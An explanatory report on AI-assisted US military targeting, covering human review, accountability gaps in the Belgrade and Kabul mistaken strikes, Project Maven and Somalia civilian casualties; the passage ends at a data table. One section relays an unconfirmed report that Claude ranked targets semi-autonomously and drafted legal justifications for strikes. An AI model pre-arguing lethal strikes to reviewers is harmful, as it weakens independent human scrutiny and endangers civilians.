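# AI-Assisted Military Targeting, Human Review and Accountability for Mistaken Strikes

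## How a target is chosen, reviewed and struck

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. The United States and other military powers now use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. Software sifts satellite images, intercepted messages and other data, flags possible targets and helps staff officers build the files that commanders use when approving strikes. Such programs, called AI decision-support systems, recommend targets or actions to people but do not release weapons themselves. A person still has to approve the strike, and how well that protects against mistaken strikes depends on what the person checks.

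American officials have pointed to this human approval throughout the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In a video on 11 March he said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also said AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he told reporters that humans "are always in the loop" (IANS, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). President Trump had promised Time magazine earlier that month that a human would always make lethal decisions, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

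At a hearing on 30 April, senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about human involvement in AI-assisted targeting and also raised the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He told one senator that there "is a human in the loop on decisions that are made" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Senator Jacky Rosen then asked him to confirm that there would always be one when AI is used for lethal targeting. Hegseth replied that "we follow the law, and humans make decisions." When the chairman asked whether that meant yes, Hegseth said the answer was that they follow the law. Pressed again, he added that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

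Answering "we follow the law" is a different commitment from answering "yes". In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas explained for CNN that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences. But it sets no explicit limit on where a military may use AI in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In these statements, neither Cooper nor Hegseth described what the person deciding sees or how long that person has to decide.

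*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, divides the process into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staff may work on several phases at once, and a commander may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances.

### The building enters the files

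Suppose an army transport unit keeps spare parts for missile launchers in a two-story warehouse on the edge of a town, in a country that the United States may one day fight. Three years after American analysts first record the building, the unit moves out and a charity opens a clinic on the ground floor. War breaks out a year later.

The commander's guidance shapes what analysts look for. If the aim is to stop missile fire, analysts break the enemy's missile force into its components. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, fuel stores and the supporting roads as examples. A warehouse full of launcher parts matters because of its place in that system. The analyst who first spots the warehouse sees trucks on satellite images and perhaps reads an intercepted message. The analyst trusts that the images are labeled with the right date and place and that the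 message is translated correctly.

AI can enter at this first step. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike that the monitoring group built with the AI Now Institute from technologies already in military use. In the scenario, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in a month. When a text message arrives in a dialect the analyst cannot read, the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the machine translation. Such tools appeal to militaries that collect more information than their analysts can process. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

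Once someone nominates the warehouse as a possible target, staff open an electronic target folder for it. This is a set of linked web pages in a central repository, filed under an identification number from a national database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main US database of potential targets, and regional commands keep target databases and folders for their own war plans. Much of a target list can therefore exist before fighting begins. Anyone who opens this folder four years later will read that the building stores launcher parts. The doctrine calls for continuous updating, but staff have to divide their attention between a quiet warehouse and every other entry.

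Target development means identifying a possible target, describing it and building the file on which a commander approves it. It has basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each requiring a minimum set of data. A separate instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff contains the standards and a sample checklist. Specialists known as targeteers ask how much the missile force depends on the warehouse, how fast the enemy could replace it and what it would take to destroy it. After the intermediate stage and a quality check, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. A certified analyst measures the exact point for the weapon to hit, in three dimensions, but this measurement can be perfect even if the description of the warehouse is a year out of date.

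Software now moves some of the information between these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how the Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by Palantir, identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders. According to Lyngaas's account of the demonstration, people previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine separate systems. The single workflow is faster, but it also removes some of the occasions when a person had to read an entry in order to retype it.

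### Vetting, validation and legal review

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. It is the most important step for catching a change in a building's use, such as a warehouse that has become a clinic, but the doctrine makes it optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet a target when it has a high risk of being mischaracterized or may serve civilians as well as the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the riskiest cases.

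This is a reasonable way to ration scarce analysts, but it has a circular flaw. The warehouse needs vetting because its use has changed, and staff who have not noticed the change have no particular reason to rate it as high-risk. Change-detection software could help here as much as at the first sighting, if someone runs it on buildings already on file. A warning from the agencies does not stop a strike, because their replies leave the commander's authority intact. The replies exist to clarify the uncertainty about a target, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", and the commander carries that risk.

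Target validation checks whether a vetted target is lawful and fits the commander's aims and rules. A validation board or similar body compares the candidate's file with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The doctrine describes validation as a check of vetted targets, but vetting is optional, so a board may be relying on vetting that nobody did.

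Staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. They keep it separate from the target lists and update it continuously. The clinic would be spared if someone had added it to the no-strike list.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law, in which three duties matter most. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at fighters and military objectives. In a memo of 26 May, Cooper reminded his command of this duty and applied it to "every target nomination" as well as every strike, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take feasible precautions requires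 an attacker to do what is practicable to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm.

The lawyer applies these duties to the facts in the folder. A store of launcher parts is a lawful target and a working clinic is not, so if the store has since become a clinic, the lawyer can give legally correct advice based on outdated facts. Only the duty of precaution requires checking whether the folder is current. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and analysts available, so the pace of a campaign affects both the staff's work and what the law requires of them.

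### Estimate, approval, release and assessment

Specialists next match a weapon to the building, using models that predict what each munition will do to a structure of that size and hardness. Trained and certified staff then produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the decision does not rest on numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

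For the warehouse, the estimator starts with the folder, which records soldiers and crates inside and some houses down the road. The estimate would leave out the clinic's patients, because nobody earlier in the process knows about them. It would therefore come out low, which would keep the case at a lower level of command. An early mistake about what a building is can thus reduce later scrutiny of the strike.

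The next step is sign-off, the recorded approval of a target or strike by a person with authority to give it. In a planned campaign, subordinate commands nominate targets and staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft list. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, or delegates that decision. Target folders are long, so staff condense them into short briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. At this point the human in the loop may have a line on a list and a few sentences of explanation, and software may have helped produce both. Lyngaas reported that retired General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at CENTCOM, has praised AI for bringing commanders hundreds of thousands of data points "in a more coherent fashion".

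The doctrine provides one more chance to identify the clinic, but only if an intelligence agency has a concern to raise. The agencies should be able to raise their concerns again before the commander decides, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated".

The unit that will carry out the strike receives an order with details of the target. Its planners are supposed to check that the target still serves the commander's objectives and that its location is accurate. The doctrine also calls for positive identification, which means identifying the target from its observed characteristics, by eye or electronically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that, for a planned target, the steps at this stage "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although they can lead to a change or a cancellation. A crew that compares the building below with the picture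 in the folder will find that they match, but it takes on trust what goes on inside. A queue of patients at the door might make the crew hesitate, if anyone could see it from that height and was looking at that hour.

Battle damage assessment is the analysis of what a strike hit and with what effect. Analysts first confirm the impact and estimate the physical damage, then work out how the damage affects the target's function and the wider system. Staff also assess collateral damage. But if the target file wrongly lists a building as a store for launcher parts, an analyst who sees an image of its rubble has good reason to record a success, and the first sign of the mistake may well come from local residents.

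### Targets of opportunity

The warehouse has so far been a deliberate target, one that planners know about and schedule in advance. Forces also strike targets of opportunity, which were not selected in the current planning cycle and turn up during operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The staff then follows a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of care apply, but the work is less detailed. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the sequence itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For certain fleeting targets, such as a long-sought enemy leader, the top commander can decide beforehand to accept a higher risk.

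A rushed strike can also rely on an old file. A target of opportunity may be unexpected, or it may be a building that has been on the target list for years without making the day's plan. If trucks pull up outside the clinic one morning, an officer can find its folder, see "launcher parts" and have a reason to hurry.

In a fictional scenario by Airwars, an algorithm gives a man named Christo a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, and the system classes anyone with seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The analyst scrolls through machine-translated social media posts, skips part of the file and confirms the rating, and the command quickly signs off. The scenario shows that a person can approve every step and still check very little, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without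 enough independent checking. It is not evidence of how often this happens.

In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley stated that the US military used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during the fighting with Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes. Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*, put the total at more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, or about 355 a day.

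Each target may have received more than three minutes of review, because many teams work in parallel and staff may have approved planned targets long before the war. Outsiders can't calculate the review time per target because they don't know how many reviewers CENTCOM had or how many of the targets were new. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order goes out.

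### Recommending, firing and supervising

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave Task & Purpose the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-equipped sensor detects movement. None of the software in the warehouse's story fires anything. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is useful, and American officials classify their systems as support. But a recommendation can still largely determine the outcome if the people who receive it have no independent view of the target.

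A human "in the loop" must approve a strike before it can go ahead. A human "on the loop" supervises and can step in if the machine makes a mistake, but the strike goes ahead if that person does nothing. Salon (2026) reported that debate about military AI has been moving from the first arrangement toward the second.

An officer who approves a long list and objects only when an entry looks odd is formally in the loop but works much like a supervisor. The Pentagon's main rule, a 2023 directive, does not clearly rule this out. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas noted, does not say what levels are appropriate. Its wording also concerns weapons rather than files like the one where the problem with the warehouse began.

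### Causing harm, being responsible and answering for it

If the strike goes ahead and kills patients, the causes of their deaths include the analyst who wrote the first entry, whoever failed to update it, any program that ranked the target, the board, the commander and the crew. Software can be a cause just as a person can, because causing a harm only means being part of how it came about.

A person is responsible if they had a duty and a real chance to act differently, and fell short. The Pentagon said in a statement to Lyngaas that the person who operates an AI tool and the commanders above that person are responsible for using it lawfully, and the software is not. That position does not single out any one of these people.

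Being made to answer means that someone, such as a court, a superior officer or a legislature, has the power to demand an explanation and impose consequences. This is different from being responsible, since a responsible person may never have to answer, and a commander may have to answer for a subordinate's mistake.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. In the warehouse case, the lawyer, the estimator, the commander and the crew could each say yes, because each relied on a file that earlier staff had approved. If investigators accept all of these answers and cannot establish who should have updated the entry, the result is an accountability gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which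 no person or body can be made to answer.

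## Earlier mistaken strikes: Belgrade 1999 and Kabul 2021

Accountability gaps are older than AI targeting software. On 7 May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and on 29 August 2021 an American drone strike killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul. Staff had worked on the Belgrade target for weeks, while the team in Kabul noticed the aid worker's car in the morning and struck it that afternoon. People approved each step in both cases. American officials investigated both strikes and published at least some of their findings, which do not mention any software that recommended either target.

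### The embassy in Belgrade

NATO was bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 over its repression in Kosovo. In March, CIA officers began considering a strike on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. The CIA normally advised on which kinds of targets mattered and left the military to assemble the files. This time it nominated the target and assembled the file itself, and The Independent reported that it nominated no other target in the campaign. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his officers had no procedural guidelines for this work (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

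The officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but they needed coordinates for a guided bomb, and none of their three maps showed the directorate. According to Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering's presentation to the Chinese government, an intelligence officer started from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, whose addresses and positions were clear (Pickering, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that its house numbers followed the same sequence as those on the parallel streets. They did not, and the officer mistakenly chose the location of the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the real headquarters. The US military teaches this technique for locating distant points on the ground when an approximate position is good enough.

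Nobody at the three CIA review meetings on the nomination asked how the officer had found the building, and the file sent to the military included no warning that the location was an estimate. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told Congress that senior officers who approve targets normally assume the location is right and ask instead about military value and the risk to civilians. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, argued that they would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method. He may be right, but the assumption he described makes this less certain.

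Staff checked whether any embassies, hospitals or schools stood nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had its old address, about four miles away. The no-strike list, which Pickering called the "no-hit list", repeated the outdated entry because staff had not compiled it independently of the target databases. When reviewers at US European Command checked the coordinates, they compared the target sheet with what an analyst at the government's mapping agency had put into the database. This could show that the two matched, but not that either was right. More reviewers using the same data would probably have made no difference. Intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department were also supposed to examine the file, but by mistake they never did.

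Pickering acknowledged that the embassy's correct address was in the phone book and that many American officials knew it. A 1997 intelligence report also contained the address, but nobody had copied it into the databases. Tenet said that nobody consulted the employees who knew the location because nobody was looking for the embassy. He explained that the databases existed to catalog targets and that keeping them current was often the first work cut when resources were tight. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* recalled his remarks in March 2026, when early findings pointed to outdated target data in the strike on the Minab school.

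### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building. Targeting was not part of his usual work, and he had heard of the nomination by chance, but he remembered seeing information that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but did not manage to pass it on before he left for training on 6 and 7 May. He did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

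When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he got through to another in Naples, the aircraft was already on its way. The two sides later remembered the call differently. According to the CIA testimony, officers in Europe thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. He never suspected that it was an embassy. No senior manager heard about his doubts in time, and he seems to have had no way to raise them except by phoning whichever officers he could reach.

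Around midnight a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 staff. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at.

### Who answered for Belgrade

Officials were quicker to say who was not to blame than who was. Pickering cleared the bomber crew because they could not have made out a flag at night from that height. Hamre cleared the mapping agency because the analyst had used its map for a purpose it was not made for. Tenet accepted "ultimate responsibility" for intelligence's part in the mistake, but told Congress that no single organization or individual had caused it. At the same hearing, Hamre said the bombing was ultimately the Defense Department's error. He favored punishment for intentional wrongdoing, but better systems and procedures in response to honest mistakes.

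The CIA punished people even though their mistakes were honest. In April 2000 it dismissed a mid-level employee, Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-Embassy* for Voice of America. The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing* said this person was blamed for incorrectly targeting the embassy. Six others, including a senior official and four managers, received penalties ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts.

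These penalties applied only to CIA staff, although reviewers at European Command and the Pentagon had passed the same file. A CIA employee sued the agency under a pseudonym. His lawyers said he was among mid- and lower-ranking employees who were "falsely blamed", according to Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. He claimed that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with sources who knew Belgrade firsthand. The Chinese government did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. It called Pickering's explanation "unconvincing" and demanded severe punishment for those responsible, CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported.

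### The drone strike in Kabul

The Kabul strike came near the end of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, described the day hour by hour at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the previous 36 hours his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of which conflicted. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones watched a compound that intelligence linked to the group, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

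The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer at Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The strike team followed him for eight hours as he picked up passengers, stopped at the group's office and dropped people off. At the first compound a man handed over a bag. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later said this mattered to the team because the airport attack had involved a computer bag (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*). At around 11:20 the men unloaded bags and jugs from the car, and at about the same time the team received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. In the afternoon analysts saw men load heavy objects into the car and feared they were explosives. The objects later appeared to be water jugs,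 according to Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

At 4:51 the car backed into the compound where Ahmadi lived, about three kilometers from the airport, the closest it had come all day. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car. CIVIC, an organization that works to protect civilians in war, listed the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children (aged 20, 16 and 10), his 30-year-old cousin Naser, and five other children between two and seven years old.

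McKenzie told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a person's normal routine. Both statements can be true, because the team had eight hours of video of Ahmadi but no information about how he spent an ordinary working day. They therefore had little reason to see the jugs and the stops as routine.

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it. He attributed the deaths to a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new information as support for an existing belief) and communication breakdowns. He told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car. The support teams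 who operated the drones could add context only by typing into a secure chat.

Investigators also found evidence of a child at the compound in video from two minutes before the launch. Nobody had noticed it at the time. "You have to be looking for it," Lambert quotes Said. Said had weeks to study footage that the team had only hours to assess. But McKenzie said the team fired when it did partly to reduce the risk to civilians, so somebody should have been looking for them. Said recommended safeguards against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike and a review of how teams check for civilians.

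### No one disciplined for Kabul

Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". He left discipline to the chain of command.

The task went to McKenzie and to General Richard Clarke, the head of US special operations forces. Neither recommended discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted that in December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. Austin's spokesman said the cause was a breakdown in process and execution, with no negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. Steven Kwon, who led the aid group, called the outcome "shocking".

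In September McKenzie declared himself "fully responsible for this strike". Three months later he was one of the two officers advising on whether anyone should be punished for it. His public statement and his answers to reporters did not lead to any penalty for him or anyone under him.

It is harder to tell whether AI played any part in the Kabul strike than in the Belgrade strike. McKenzie said "we selected this car based on its movement" at a known location, which suggests that people made the choice. But software could have helped sort the video or the intercepted messages without the published summary mentioning it. For Belgrade, the account of the officer drawing lines on a map is detailed enough to show that a person made the original mistake.

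### Personal fault, faulty process and what the public can check

In the Belgrade case, investigators identified a first error by a particular officer, and the CIA treated that error and some of the management around it as personal failings. Officials described the outdated databases and the circular check as failures of process. Said found no comparable first error in Kabul. The bag, the jugs and the stops each gave the team some reason for suspicion, and he treated the whole sequence, including the team's failure to notice the child, as a failure of process.

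Critics thought this placed too little responsibility on the wider system. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that it is hard to treat such errors as honest mistakes made in the moment, because a drone strike involves complex analysis. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quoted a critic who said that investigators "never look at the big picture" and that the problem is nearly always how people assess intelligence. If so, the people who design and oversee the methods of assessment bear some responsibility, and an inquiry that concentrates on one strike team is unlikely to examine their role.

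Politics may also have contributed to the difference in punishment. China was a permanent member of the UN Security Council, and Washington wanted its support on Kosovo. Ahmadi's surviving relatives had no comparable leverage. Time pressure differed too, and two cases are too few to tell which of these factors mattered most.

The embassy inquiry also published much more than the Kabul inquiry. Within eleven weeks of the bombing, the public could read which buildings the officer had used as reference points and when the doubting officer had made his calls, but not either officer's name. For Kabul, the Pentagon released a short fact sheet. CENTCOM's own earlier inquiry became public only in January 2023, as 66 partly redacted pages, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023)). Obtaining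 about 25 minutes of footage took another such lawsuit, according to The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians*.

Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reported that, according to the CENTCOM papers, analysts believed within three hours that the Kabul strike had killed three children. Officials kept defending the strike until McKenzie's briefing nearly three weeks later. Outsiders can judge the CIA's reasoning about Belgrade for themselves, but they have to take the finding of no negligence in Kabul largely on trust.

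### Organizations, speed and volume

These cases support the argument that accountability gaps come from how organizations divide up work, not from AI. In Belgrade, people who did not know how the officer had made his estimate treated it as fact. In Kabul, a suspicion about a car shaped how a whole team interpreted the next eight hours of events. Both times, many people contributed to the mistake, which made it hard to say how much responsibility each of them had. These problems would remain if AI were removed from targeting.

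However, the argument shows only that a gap can open without AI, not whether AI widens it. These cases are a poor test of that because they involved so few targets. Hamre said that NATO attacked over 900 targets in 78 days, or about 12 a day. The Pentagon's AI chief counted 2,000 targets in four days of the Iran war, or about 500 a day. Hamre counted the embassy as the only one of the 900 that staff had misidentified during target development. At that rate, 2,000 targets would produce about two such errors in four days. The true rate in 1999 may have been higher, since the Pentagon had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage. Software could lower the error rate, for example by comparing target databases with phone directories, or raise it by producing more candidates than people can check.

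Faster targeting also leaves less time to act on doubts. The officer who suspected a mistake in 1999 first called Naples three days before the bombing, but the strike still went ahead. An officer with similar doubts would have less chance of stopping a strike in a campaign where staff find and hit a target within hours. More time per target doesn't guarantee that staff will catch a mistake, however. McKenzie said his forces tracked nobody else in Kabul that day as closely as they tracked Ahmadi.

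## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the program through which the Pentagon brought AI into targeting. It began in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The name Maven now refers both to computer-vision models that find and label objects in images and to the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. The platform combines data from many sources, suggests and ranks targets, matches weapons to them and passes them on for approval.

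The detection models feed the platform but can also run without it, and the two fail in different ways. A detection model can label a rock as a building, while the platform can display every detection correctly and still show an officer a file that is years out of date.

Most of the program's public history comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the program has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus also says insiders may sometimes have given Manson a selective view.

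### Finding objects in images

A computer-vision model learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects. It then labels similar patterns in new images, for example as a vehicle or a person. Drone video is a rapid series of still images, and the first Maven models assessed each one separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a label could appear on one frame and vanish on the next, which distracted the analysts. The way the display marked a person also mattered, because a colored blob could hide whether the object on their shoulder was a weapon, while a box left the person visible.

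The models work best on scenes that resemble their training images. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they performed poorly on images of snow and tanks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that American staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight.

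Even a correct label identifies only the type of object and its position. An analyst cannot learn from it who is in a vehicle or why they are driving there, so someone still has to work out whether the vehicle is a lawful target.

### Preparing a strike on one screen

At first, analysts saw Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven until late 2021, wanted a single digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would build it, but Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

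The platform now draws on about 179 data feeds, Manson told Bateman. They include radar, satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals. The platform combines these into a shared picture of the battlefield, suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them. The Arms Control Association reported that it then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes courses of action, including the route of attack and the munitions. After a strike, it can process the damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes.

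Many of the Maven Smart System's functions speed up work that people still do in some form. Staff can plan a strike in minutes by clicking and dragging on one screen, a task that used to take hours or days, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Analysts no longer have to search the video for an object the system has detected, or retype information from one program into another. Manson reported in 2023 and 2024 that the platform's developers counted six points in a decision cycle where humans took part. Computers were taking over at three of these points, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

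The people who remain may not examine each case closely. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus sees the quotation, which comes from Manson's book, as a sign that the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting is shrinking. One officer's description does not establish how often people work this way or whether they had checked the targets beforehand.

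Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that he also put Maven's capacity at 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to pursue and which to drop. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds. This is a rough guide to the pressure on reviewers, because Whitworth did not say that any team had worked at that pace, and many of the decisions would be dismissals, which carry less risk to civilians.

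### Claude and its replacements

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, came later. The Arms Control Association reported that Anthropic's model Claude became part of the platform in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti's sources said it quickly scanned and summarized relevant documents. The Arms Control Association wrote that with Claude added, commanders could generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

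Air Force Times reported that Claude itself ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike. It gave no source, and neither Albergotti nor Arms Control Association mentions legal drafting. If the report is right, a military lawyer might start from a draft that already argues for the strike.

Manson told Bateman that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. None of these accounts describes Claude approving a strike or releasing a weapon. Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that language models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions, though Palantir expected them to do more of the planning. That assessment covered the models of the time, and the Pentagon has since switched to others.

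A model that only summarizes reports can still affect the outcome. In the case of the warehouse that became a clinic, the one useful sentence might be on page 30 of an old report. Including that sentence in the summary could save the patients, because the commander would otherwise have no reason to open the report.

Claude is no longer in the platform. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon moved all its Maven and Palantir work to other models "months ago", its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan,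 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Neither man cited any measurements. Language models differ in what they leave out and what they make up, so tests of Claude in this role would be weak evidence of how its successors perform.

### Somalia and Barisha

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that Maven's models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia, the team installed them at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose the country partly because a failure there would attract less attention, and because one member knew a commander. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

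The first models were poor. According to *Point, click, destroy*, they sometimes labeled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor then worked alongside them and persuaded them to try it again. During a live raid, a model flagged a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, and some skeptics began to change their minds. Even so, Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong.

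In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 meters away, two farm laborers were driving their friend Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing the two laborers, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

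The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. But the commander needed to know whether the people in it threatened the raid, which an object label could not show. The software still changed what happened, since the Americans might never have noticed the vehicle without it. In a real ambush, the same detection could have saved American lives. Here, it left the commander to judge an unknown vehicle in the middle of a raid. Seven years later, the public still does not know what other information the commander had.

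### The rise in civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. Airwars compared the strikes it had recorded and attributed to US forces in the two years up to December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the analysis and is the source of the counts below.

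| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
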